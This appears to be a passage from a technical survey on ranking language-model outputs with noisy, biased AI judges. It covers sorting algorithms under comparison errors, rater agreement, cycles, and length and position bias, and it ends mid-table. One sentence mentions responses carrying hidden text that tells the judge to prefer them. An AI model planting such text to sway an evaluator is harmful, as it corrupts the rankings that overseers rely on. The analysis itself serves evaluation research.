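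As with neighbours, comparisons with outputs that are better than both or worse than both are no help under a constant error rate. Two outputs g ranks apart therefore have 2g−1 relevant verdicts: the direct one, and two for each of the g−1 outputs between them. If a method somehow knew the true rank of every other output, it could do no better than follow the majority of these verdicts. At p = 0.2 that majority is wrong this often:

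| Gap in true rank | Relevant verdicts | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 19 | 0.16% |
| 17 | 33 | 0.0055% |

These error rates are the same as for repeated votes with independent errors, but here the gap determines the number of votes, and a larger budget can't increase it.

A real method must also work out the other ranks, so it cannot do better than these figures on average over all possible true orders. Their sum over all 4,950 pairs of 100 outputs is 43, so a method will make at least 43 inversions on average. For a long list of n outputs, the minimum is about np(1−p)/(1−2p)².

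Geissmann and colleagues prove the corresponding growth rates by considering two possible true orders that differ only by swapping two outputs g ranks apart. The judge could give the same set of verdicts under either order. Only 2g−1 of these verdicts are right under one order and wrong under the other, so the set is at least (p/(1−p))^(2g−1) times as likely under one order as under the other. Given these verdicts, a method returns the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. It therefore puts the pair in the wrong order with probability at least ½(p/(1−p))^(2g−1).

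For neighbours this probability does not depend on n, so the expected total dislocation must grow at least like n. For outputs separated by a suitable multiple of log n ranks, it is still about 1/n, so no method can keep the maximum dislocation below order log n with high probability. In a list of 1,000 outputs, for example, 990 pairs are ten ranks apart. At p = 0.2, the table's figure of 0.16% means that any method puts at least 1.6 of these pairs in the wrong order on average. Each time a method reverses such a pair, it places at least one of the two outputs six or more places from its true rank.

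### The order that agrees with the most verdicts

Braverman and Mossel showed that the order contradicting the fewest verdicts achieves both growth rates. With high probability, its total dislocation is of order n and its maximum dislocation is of order log n. If every comparison has the same error rate p, it is also the most likely true order, because an order that contradicts k of M verdicts would, if true, have produced them with probability p^k (1−p)^(M−k), which falls as k rises.

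The proof of the bound on total dislocation compares the probability that a wrong order wins with the number of wrong orders. An order with I inversions can match or beat the true order only if the judge erred on at least half of those I pairs, which has probability at most e^(−2I(1/2−p)²). The number of orders with total dislocation at most cn grows only exponentially in n, far more slowly than n!. Once c is large enough, the probability falls faster than the number of orders grows, so it is unlikely that any order with a larger total dislocation wins. At p = 0.2, the proof needs c to be slightly above 100, so it guarantees nothing for lists shorter than about 300, where even a random order puts outputs less than 100 places from their true ranks on average.

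To bound the maximum dislocation, suppose the order with the fewest contradictions puts one output far from its true rank. Moving it back can't reduce the number of contradictions, so either the judge erred on an unusually large share of the comparisons between this output and those it passed, or many nearby outputs are also far out of place. The first becomes exponentially less likely as the distance grows, and the bound on total dislocation, applied to that part of the list, rules out the second.

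*Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) extends both bounds to verdicts of varying strength, such as when a judge reports how sure it is. The method adds each verdict's log-odds instead of counting all verdicts equally.

Finding the order that agrees best with the verdicts is NP-hard when the verdicts are arbitrary, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. Braverman and Mossel insert outputs one at a time in random order. After each insertion, no output should need to move more than order log n places, so they search only the rearrangements within that distance. Their algorithm needs only order n log n comparisons, but its running time is n raised to a power that depends on p. Geissmann and colleagues work out from the proof that the exponent is roughly 110,525/(1−2p)⁴. At p = 0.2 that is more than 850,000, so the algorithm is impractical.

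A far simpler method is the round robin, which ranks outputs by their number of wins. At a constant error rate p, each step up in true rank adds 1−2p to an output's expected wins, while chance shifts the total by about √(np(1−p)). For 100 outputs at p = 0.2, one rank adds 0.6 expected wins and chance shifts the total by about four, so outputs end up about five places from their true ranks on average. This distance grows like √n, so the total dislocation grows like n^1.5 instead of n. Braverman and Mossel also note in their 2009 paper that the best output has only about a 1/√n probability of getting the most wins.

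Win counts are inaccurate because they include so many comparisons with outputs far away in the ranking, which add chance variation but almost no information about the order of two outputs close together. Once the rough order is known, a method can stop counting those comparisons. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, do this in stages. The first stage ranks outputs by wins. If two outputs' win counts differ enough to put their order beyond reasonable doubt, later stages replace the verdict on them with its expected value. Only pairs still in doubt contribute real verdicts, and their number shrinks with each stage.

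Window Sort gets a similar effect by narrowing the range of its comparisons. Geissmann and colleagues simulated it with persistent errors, running it 100 times at each setting:

| Error rate p | Average dislocation, 1,024 items | Average dislocation, 16,384 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1/5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1/4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1/3 | 14 | 20 |

At an error rate of p = 1/5, the maximum dislocation was 39 places with 1,024 items and 55 with 16,384. The average dislocation was 2.9 places, compared with less than one for neighbour swapping with fresh errors at the same rate.

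### Random pairs and weak judges

Window Sort chooses its comparisons as it goes. Mao and colleagues ask how good a ranking can be if the pairs are a random sample instead. With N comparisons, the best possible method leaves inversions of order

n³ / [N(1/2−p)²],

or n² if that is smaller. If N is close to the number of all pairs, this is of order n, as in Braverman and Mossel's result. If N is of order n log n, it is of order n²/log n, hardly better than a random order. Braverman and Mossel reach order n with that many comparisons because their method chooses each pair in the light of earlier verdicts.

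The rate is the same whether the sample includes each pair at most once or can include it several times, with a fresh answer each time. When N is much smaller than the number of pairs, a random sample rarely repeats a pair, so it hardly matters whether the judge would repeat its mistakes. It does matter for methods that deliberately return to the same close pairs, such as neighbour swapping and the search of Feige and colleagues.

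Mao and colleagues prove that their staged method comes within logarithmic factors of this rate if the error rate is the same for every pair. They simulated it with p = 0.25 on lists of 1,000 to 10,000 items, using a random tenth of all pairs. The number of inversions grew almost in proportion to list length, as the theory predicts.

There is also a limit on how weak the judge can be. *Statistical inference of a ranked community in a directed graph* (2024) considers one verdict on every pair of n outputs and finds that the limit depends on how the judge's advantage over a coin toss, 1/2−p, compares with 1/√n. On long lists, a nearly correct ranking is possible when the advantage is much larger than 1/√n, and no method does better than a random guess when it is much smaller. A weaker judge is enough on longer lists because each output takes part in more comparisons. For 100 outputs, 1/√n is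 0.1, which corresponds to p = 0.4, but the theorem does not give the constant, so the actual limit could be some way from 0.4.

*Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) reports that counting wins works down to roughly the same limit. More elaborate methods therefore add little when the judge is very weak. They do better than counting wins when the judge is good enough to get the rough order right and the remaining task is to order outputs of similar rank.

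### RiffleSort

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, presented the first method that achieves both optimal growth rates in order n log n time. The fastest earlier method took about n^1.5. In their 2025 paper, Geissmann and colleagues call the method RiffleSort and raise the highest error rate it can handle from 1/16 to 1/4. It works as follows:

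1. Shuffle the outputs and divide them into batches. The first two contain about √n outputs each, and each later batch is twice as large as the one before, except that the last takes whatever remains. For 100 outputs the batches have 10, 10, 20, 40 and 20.
2. Sort the first batch with a routine called BasketSort.
3. Use a routine called NoisySearch to estimate where each output of the next batch belongs in the current list.
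4. Insert the whole batch at the estimated positions.
5. Run BasketSort on the longer list to repair the order locally, then return to step 3 until no batches remain.

**NoisySearch** is a binary search that can backtrack, like the one by Feige and colleagues. Their search may compare the new output X with the same output B several times, while NoisySearch compares X with B's neighbours. To check whether X belongs in an interval, it compares X with a small group of outputs beyond each end and follows each group's majority verdict. When it checks the same end again, it uses the next outputs further out, so it never compares X with the same output twice. The list is only approximately sorted, so the groups start far enough outside the interval to be on the correct side of it.

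Suppose the list has m outputs, none more than d places from its true rank, with d at least ln m. For any p below one half, NoisySearch then takes order log m time and places X within a constant multiple of d of its correct position, failing with probability of order 1/m⁶. The result requires that the order of the list not depend on the judge's errors about X. The initial shuffle ensures this, because X's batch is random and the judge has not yet compared X with anything.

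Inserting a batch makes the order worse, since each new output may be slightly misplaced and push others out of place. But a random batch spreads fairly evenly over the true order, so only a limited number of new outputs fall in any short stretch. Geissmann and colleagues use this to show that the maximum dislocation grows by at most a constant factor.

BasketSort brings the dislocation back down. It cuts the list into baskets of w outputs, where no output is more than w places from its true rank. It compares each output with those in its own basket and in the three baskets on either side, and estimates the output's rank from its wins. It then reorders the list by these estimates, reduces w and repeats. If m outputs start at most d places from their true ranks, BasketSort takes order md time and ends with a maximum dislocation of order log m and a total dislocation of order m. The probability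 that it fails to achieve this is of order 1/m³.

RiffleSort is fast only because it uses both routines. BasketSort alone would take order n² time on a shuffled list, where d is close to n. After NoisySearch has placed a batch, d is only of order log n, so BasketSort can repair the list in order m log n time. The list roughly doubles between repairs, so all the repairs together take order n log n time.

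RiffleSort thus alternates between a global stage and a local one. NoisySearch finds a new output's neighbourhood by comparing it with outputs from across the list, and BasketSort then compares outputs within order log n places of each other. Gu and Xu's optimal method for fresh errors has a similar division, but its local stage can compare two neighbours repeatedly until their order is nearly certain. BasketSort has to infer their order from single verdicts on many nearby pairs.

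The limit of 1/4 comes from BasketSort and applies only if every pair has the same error rate. If some pairs may have error rates close to zero, the highest rate must be below 1/11. Unequal rates distort win counts. Suppose Z is better than both X and Y. With equal error rates, X and Y have the same chance of beating Z. If the judge errs more often when comparing X with Z than Y with Z, X is more likely to beat Z even if it is no better than Y. GPT-5 erred on about a third of the close pairs in Landesberg's side-by-side test, so it satisfies neither condition. It is an open problem whether any method can handle every error rate below one half in order n log n time.

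The proven constants are also far too large to predict how RiffleSort would do on a real list. At p = 0.2, the bound on the average dislocation is more than 60 billion places. The Window Sort simulations, where the average was 2.9 places, are a better guide to what sorting by win counts over shrinking ranges can achieve.

### Errors on different pairs

Persistent-error theory lets the judge repeat its mistakes, but it still assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. Being wrong about A and B must not make the judge more likely to be wrong about A and C. Braverman and Mossel remark that their proofs can work under a weaker condition, that each verdict is right with probability at least 1−p whatever the other verdicts were.

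Some condition like this is necessary because indirect evidence can correct a wrong verdict only if the cause of the error doesn't also affect that evidence. In the example of the outputs ranked 11 and 16, eight indirect verdicts outweighed the direct one. But if the judge preferred the output ranked 16 because it was longer, it may well prefer that output to the four in between for the same reason.

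*Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* studies an extreme case in which all the errors involve a small number, b, of corrupted outputs. A comparison that includes a corrupted output can have either result, even one chosen by an adversary, while all other comparisons are correct. A response with hidden text telling the judge to prefer it might behave like a corrupted output.

Dislocation is a poor measure here. If a corrupted output moves from the top of a list of n outputs to the bottom, every other output shifts by one place. The total dislocation is then 2(n−1), even though the other outputs are still in the correct order. The paper instead uses the size of the largest set of outputs that are in the correct order relative to one another.

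When every pair has a verdict, a simple algorithm can make this set large. It finds three outputs whose verdicts form a cycle, removes all three, and repeats until no cycles remain. Each removed trio includes at least one corrupted output, because verdicts among clean outputs never form a cycle. The algorithm then sorts the remaining outputs and puts the removed ones anywhere. At least n−3b outputs end up in the right relative order, or 91 out of 100 if three are corrupted.

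The paper's own method, a modified quicksort, comes close to this with far fewer comparisons. For any chosen ε above zero, it leaves at least n−(3+ε)b outputs in the right relative order on average, using order n(log n)³/ε² comparisons. Ordinary quicksort can pick a corrupted output as its pivot. If the verdicts on that pivot are random, they split the clean outputs at random, and over all rounds this can put order b log n outputs out of place instead of order b.

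Checking whether a pivot forms cycles with randomly chosen pairs catches some corrupted outputs, but others may be in few cycles and still split the list badly. Clean outputs can also be in many cycles because of the corrupted ones. The method therefore removes cycles found by random sampling until few are left. It then accepts a pivot only if the pivot splits the list fairly evenly and belongs to few cycles.

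The guarantee is useful only when the errors are concentrated on a few outputs. If a judge comparing 100 outputs erred at random on one pair in five, it would make about 990 mistakes, involving nearly every output. Most outputs would then count as corrupted, and n−3b would be negative.

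## Error rates that depend on the pair being judged

Most of the theorems so far assume that every pair of outputs has the same error rate, or that no pair's error rate exceeds a ceiling well below one half. Landesberg's data fit these assumptions badly, since GPT-5 made far more mistakes on close pairs than on distant ones. Other recent measurements show a similar pattern, and it affects which comparisons are worth making.

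Measuring p directly requires a task with a known true order. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used medical licensing exams, where examinees' answers show how hard each question is. They took 667 questions from an exam for doctors and 528 from one for physician assistants, and asked six language models which of two questions was harder. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was right on about 64% of pairs in both exams, and on more than 80% of the pairs furthest apart in difficulty.

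The older Gemma 3 27B was right on only 56% and 53% of pairs, and on the second exam it stayed close to chance even when the questions differed moderately in difficulty. Yet it gave the same answer in both presentation orders on more than 80% of pairs, so consistency does not show that a judge is accurate. More comparisons did not improve its ranking on the second exam, which had a correlation of about 0.06 with true difficulty whether each question took part in five comparisons or 40. The error rate therefore falls with the true gap only if the judge's criteria for quality are at least roughly right.

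### How often raters agree

For most outputs nobody knows the true order, so researchers report how often judges agree. Agreement depends heavily on the task. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters check answers against objective criteria, such as a computed value or a required field. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compare whole deliverables without knowing who or what produced them. A first grading takes an expert 109 minutes on average. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept only the labels they were strongly confident in. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the task is to judge which of two arguments is more persuasive.

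| Task | Source | Humans with each other | AI judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria, pass or fail | *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Safety research proposals | Baig and colleagues | 77% (estimated) | 60% (best model) |
| Professional deliverables | *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
| Persuasive arguments | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 72% (with the majority) |

Two other studies compare AI judges with a human majority. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, and the AI judge matched their majority on 81.3%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons between research plans.

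Much of the disagreement concerns pairs that at least one rater finds too close to call. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of answers and allowed ties. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. AI judges also agree more when ties are excluded. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time overall, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither called a tie.

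Agreement also falls when the outputs come from similar models. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed on 78% of comparisons on average. They agreed least about Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model, and most about pairs with an obvious difference in strength, such as Gemini 3 Pro and the small Gemma 3 4B. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gave seven human raters 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because AI models disagreed about them, and agreement among the raters ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the pair.

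### What agreement reveals about the error rate

Suppose a true order exists and two raters err independently, each with the same error rate p on every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is a = (1−p)² + p². Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(2a−1)) / 2.

If we treat the 71% agreement between experts in *GDPval* as agreement on a plain choice between two options, each expert errs on about 18% of pairs. The automated grader agrees with the experts 66% of the time, so its error rate would be about 25%.

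The formula underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. If both raters guess at random on the harder half of the pairs and are always right on the rest, they agree on 75% of pairs. From this, the formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. The formula also underestimates the error rate when raters tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree while both being wrong. Without assuming independence, 71% agreement implies only that the two raters' average error rate is at least 14.5%, since one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. Even this bound assumes that the outputs have a true order, which they may not have when the judgment is a matter of taste.

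In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI judge matched the human majority more often than two humans matched each other. This comparison favors the AI, because a majority is less noisy than a single vote and so is easier for anyone to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes two fairer tests. The first holds out each human in turn and compares that person with the others' pooled label. The second treats the AI judge as one more rater and compares only individuals. The paper also warns against judging an AI on the items that divided the human panel. Selecting those items lowers the measured human agreement, so even a human judge could seem better than the panel.

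Pooling alone probably does not explain the result for persuasive arguments. If humans err independently, 56% agreement implies an average error rate of at least 33%. A single human would then match even a perfectly accurate majority at most 67% of the time, but the AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time.

### A Bradley-Terry example

*Can LLMs Rank?* studies a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the scores are equally spaced, so that each output leads the next by the same amount β. When two outputs are g ranks apart, the judge errs with probability

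1 / (1 + e^(βg)).

An error rate of 45% on neighbours requires e^β = 0.55/0.45, so β is about 0.2. The error rate for items ten ranks apart is then 1/(1 + e^2.007), or 12%. The table also gives the average number of votes required by Gu and Xu's stopping rule to be 95% sure of a pair's order, and the damage from wrongly swapping the pair in an otherwise perfect order.

| Gap in true rank | Error rate | Average votes for 95% certainty | Weighted inversions from a wrong swap |
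|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 136 | 1 |
| 5 | 27% | 6 | 25 |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 1 | 400 |

Settling the order of two neighbours in the true ranking takes more than 50 times as many votes as settling a pair ten ranks apart, and prevents a hundredth of the damage. A local schedule uses its votes on such neighbours once the list is nearly in order. At the start, adjacent outputs in a random order of 100 are about 34 ranks apart on average, and the judge errs on about 6% of such comparisons. As the order improves, adjacent outputs become more alike and the error rate climbs towards 45%.

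The 6% is also the average over all 4,950 pairs, so a developer who tested this judge on random pairs would estimate p = 0.06. That is far too low for a local schedule. For a global schedule, it gives the right number of errors but exaggerates the damage, because the errors fall mostly on pairs close in rank. When the order is perfect, one swap decision on a random pair adds an average of 3.8 weighted inversions with this judge, compared with 102 at a constant error rate of 6%.

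This weakens the main argument against swapping at any distance, the theorem that total dislocation grows like n² in the long run. If β stays fixed as the list grows, nearly all wrong verdicts involve outputs within about 20 ranks of each other. The probability of picking such a pair shrinks like 1/n, but the comparisons that would repair a misplacement of a given size become rarer at the same rate. The balance between damage and repair therefore barely depends on n, which suggests that total dislocation grows only like n. This is a rough argument, not a proof. Neighbour swapping would still end with a better order, as it did in Geissmann and Penna's simulations.

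The argument fails if scores get closer together as the list grows. If 1,000 outputs cover the same range of scores as 100 did, neighbours are a tenth as far apart, and two outputs separated by a tenth of the list are as hard to judge as before. Wrong swaps can again move outputs by a fixed fraction of the list, so total dislocation grows like n². Sampling more answers to one question from one model is probably closer to this case.

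### The pairs that decide a ranking

Developers often choose a judge by how rarely it changes its verdict when the two outputs swap positions, how rarely it produces cycles, and how often it agrees with people. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker argue that these measures mostly reflect close pairs, even though the ranking's accuracy depends on distant ones. Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in score. In the example above, reversing a verdict on neighbours changes the fit by 0.2 and reversing one on outputs ten ranks apart changes it by 2, but agreement rates count both reversals equally.

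They first tested this in a simulation. They drew scores from a normal distribution, generated human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry formula, and created artificial judges that each agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in where they disagreed, with some spreading their disagreements evenly and others concentrating them on distant pairs. The more a judge disagreed on distant pairs, the worse its ranking. The differences shrank when overall agreement was higher, or when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

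Brocai and Becker then tested six small language models on two sets of 200 texts. The first, CLEAR, contains school texts that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding. The second, ASAP 2.0, contains student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for CLEAR. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the human ranking, and "distant" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

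| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict in both orders, distant pairs | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 12B produced the best ranking, although it changed its verdict on 43% of close pairs. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 91% of them, yet its ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4 nano's. Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs but only at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

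The study gives strong evidence that distant pairs matter, but weaker evidence against the usual measures. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with overall consistency and −0.61 with the rate of cycles and similar contradictions. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but a study with only 12 combinations of judge and text set could easily miss a real relationship of that size. All the judges were small models, and all the texts came from schools. The result also depends on scoring a ranking by its overall correlation with the human one, which gives little weight to the order of neighbours. A developer who needs to pick the best of eight good answers depends on close pairs, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of closely matched models.

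### When close pairs get arbitrary answers

A judge with Bradley-Terry noise is still helpful on close pairs, because it picks the better output slightly more than half the time. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) drops this assumption. In its model, each output has a numerical quality, and the judge is always right when two outputs differ by more than a threshold δ. When they differ by δ or less, the judge can give any answer, including the most harmful one. The threshold corresponds to the *just noticeable difference* in psychology, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) gives the example of home advantage, which can decide a match between similar teams but not between very unequal ones.

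As with persistent errors, repeated votes don't help here. Ajtai and colleagues therefore ask only that no output rank above another that is better by more than kδ, for a small number k. Methods that compare only neighbours can fail this standard completely. If the list starts in reverse order and neighbours differ by exactly δ, the judge can say that every neighbouring pair is already in the right order. Bubble sort then leaves the worst output on top, (n−1)δ below the best, and neighbour swapping could also leave the list in reverse order forever.

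Ranking by wins in a round robin guarantees k = 2. Suppose X is better than Y by more than 2δ. Any output that Y beats is at most δ better than Y, so it is more than δ worse than X, and X beats it too. X also beats Y, so X has more wins and ranks higher. No method that chooses its comparisons without randomness can guarantee less than 2δ. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the results don't distinguish the three, and whichever one the method picks could be 2δ worse than the best.

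Ajtai and colleagues also reach 2δ with at most 4n^1.5 comparisons. For 100 outputs that is 4,000, compared with 4,950 for the round robin, but for 10,000 outputs it is 4 million, compared with 50 million. Finding only a near-best output takes half as many. To find one, they run a round robin among about √n candidates, compare the winner with all the remaining candidates, remove those that lose, and repeat until about √n are left for a final round robin. If the true best is removed, the output that beat it is at most δ worse. That output also beats every candidate more than 2δ below the best, so those are all removed in the same round.

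Allowing a larger k reduces the number of comparisons further. For a fixed k, sorting takes on the order of n^(1+1/2^(k−1)) comparisons, or n^1.25 for k = 3. Merge sort takes only on the order of n log n, but its error can be δ log n or more.

The threshold model allows for more errors than Bradley-Terry on close pairs and fewer on distant ones. Real judges don't fully fit either model. GPT-5 erred on 6% of Landesberg's distant pairs, and one such error is enough to break the threshold model's guarantee.

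### Cycles from noise

Cycles can arise from noise alone. With a constant error rate p, three outputs form a cycle in two cases. Either the judge errs only on the outer pair, which has probability p(1−p)², or it errs on both neighbouring pairs but not the outer one, which has probability p²(1−p). The sum is p(1−p), which is 16% at p = 0.2 and 25% for a judge that guesses at random.

Measured rates are often much lower. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed a cycle, averaged over documents. The cycles were unevenly spread across documents. Between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one, depending on the judge and the criterion, and in the worst case 17 of a document's 56 trios were cyclic, close to the maximum possible, 20.

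If the error rate were constant, cycles in 4.1% of trios would imply p = 0.04. But Mistral Small 3.1, the judge with that cycle rate, reversed 13 of 28 pairs in its ranking of the eight summarizing systems compared with the human ranking. A low cycle rate is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. It is also poor evidence of low noise, because distant pairs rarely take part in a cycle. The Bradley-Terry judge from the example has a 45% error rate on neighbours, yet it would produce cycles in only about 1% of the trios among 100 outputs.

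Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found more contradictions when the outputs came from similar models. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share of questions with contradictory verdicts on three models' answers rose from 4.0% when the models were clearly different to 8.5% when all three were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% in every case, not far from what coin tosses would produce. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that asking judges to reason in writing before comparing two outputs made them more prone to cycles, even though it also made them more accurate.

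Some studies also count contradictions that involve ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes cases in which a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers one of A and C. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, these cases made up most of the contradictions, and none of the six judges produced a measurable share of true cycles. Such verdicts can be sensible, because if A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge may notice only the larger difference between A and C.

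*Can LLMs Rank?* tests whether cycles come from close pairs by measuring how the share of cyclic trios changes with the number of items. In the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed gap between neighbours, this share falls like 1/n², because most trios in a long list contain no close pair. When three small language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant, and the paper concludes that the judges depart from the Bradley-Terry model. But its shorter lists were random samples from the longer ones. A random sample has the same expected share of cyclic trios as the full list, whatever produced the cycles, so the Bradley-Terry model would also predict a constant share here.

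### Cycles without a true order

A cycle can also mean that no single order exists. Suppose three people rank the outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. More votes from the same population would remove a cycle caused by random errors, but they make these majorities clearer. One person can produce a similar pattern by weighing several qualities differently from pair to pair. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) points out that cycles arise naturally when several skills or strategies matter.

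Repeated votes can distinguish random error from a departure from Bradley-Terry. Under Bradley-Terry, the chances for two pairs in a trio determine the third. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each leads the next by a score of 1, so A leads C by 2 and should win 88% of the time. A single vote for C is unremarkable because it should happen 12% of the time, but random error cannot plausibly explain C winning 60 of 100 independent votes. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures the departure as the difference between the actual and predicted log-odds. A departure need not produce a cycle. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the order A, B, C would still agree with every majority, but Bradley-Terry scores would not fit the votes.

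Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn this into a statistical test for a whole set of items. They mainly treat comparisons that record the margin by which one item beats another. The average margins split into a part that differences between the items' scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The test fits the scores, adds up the squared differences between the observed and fitted margins, and checks whether the total is larger than noise would produce. They found persistent cycles among teams in NBA basketball results.

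The schedule determines whether such a test can work. A knockout tournament makes n−1 comparisons and never compares all three pairs within any trio, so some set of scores fits its results exactly and the test cannot detect anything. The votes must also be independent, because a judge that repeats the same mistake on every vote would produce a stable cycle, which the test would count as a real preference.

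For leaderboards, averaging over many questions seems to remove most cycles. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the questions, they found no cycles among 20 models, although some win rates still did not fit a single set of scores. But an order without cycles can still be wrong. If a judge gives every long answer the same bonus, that bias creates no cycles, so counting them cannot reveal it.

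## Biased judges and judges that err together

More votes cannot remove a bonus for length either. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula but adds c = 1.2 to the score of every long output. If the true order of six outputs is A, B, C, D, E, F, and C, E and F are long, the judge compares these scores:

| Output | Quality | Long? | Score the judge uses | Resulting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
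| A | 2.5 | no | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 2.0 | no | 2.0 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | yes | 2.7 | 1 |
| D | 1.0 | no | 1.0 | 6 |
| E | 0.5 | yes | 1.7 | 4 |
| F | 0.0 | yes | 1.2 | 5 |

The judge prefers C to the better output B 67% of the time, so a majority of 33 fresh votes favors C about 98% of the time. A method that finds the exact order with high probability would return C, A, B, E, F, D, which has four inversions, and a faster schedule would reach the same wrong order sooner.

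On a longer list, such a bonus can cause more inversions than random errors do. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, each of 100 outputs led the next by about 0.2. Suppose a random half of them are long and get a bonus of 1.78, the value a recent study fitted to the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The bonus outweighs a lead of up to eight ranks, and the order the votes converge to has 191 inversions on average. Neighbour swapping with an unbiased judge that errs on one comparison in five leaves only about 33.

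### What correlated votes are worth

Judges can also make the same mistakes for reasons nobody has identified. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors across pairs. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if the two always err on the same pairs. The variance of a sum of m votes consists of m variances and m(m−1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. The average vote therefore has 1 + (m−1)ρ times the variance it would have with independent errors, which makes the m votes worth

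m / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges with ρ = 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6. Thirty-three judges count as 3.1, and no number of judges counts as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3.

This formula describes how much the share of votes varies, but that variation does not fully determine how often the majority is wrong. The table compares three panels in which each judge errs on 20% of pairs. In the second panel, all the judges give the same verdict on 30% of pairs and err independently on the rest. In the third, each judge errs 60% of the time on the 23% of pairs that are misleading and 8% of the time on the others. The second and third panels both have ρ = 0.3.

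| Votes | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some identical verdicts | Majority wrong, some misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13% | 16% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 17% |
| 33 | 0.0055% | 6.0% | 20% |
| No limit | 0% | 6% | 23% |

In the third panel, adding votes eventually makes the majority less accurate than a single judge, because most judges err on the misleading pairs. A shared bias towards longer outputs has the same effect, because it sways all the judges on the same pairs.

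### Measurements of position and length bias

Xu, Zeng and colleagues measured both biases in fifteen language models. Each pool they used had 30 answers to a factual question, built from true and false statements. They defined an answer's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. Exactly five answers in each pool contained only true statements. About half the answers, regardless of quality, had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders.

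The table covers nine of the fifteen judges. The bonus is the fitted value of c for elaborate answers. Recall is the share of the five best answers that the ranking places in its top five. The table reports recall without and with a correction for the bonus.

| Judge | Bonus for elaboration | Chance of picking the first of two equal answers | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
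| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 75% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 21% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 8% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 30% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
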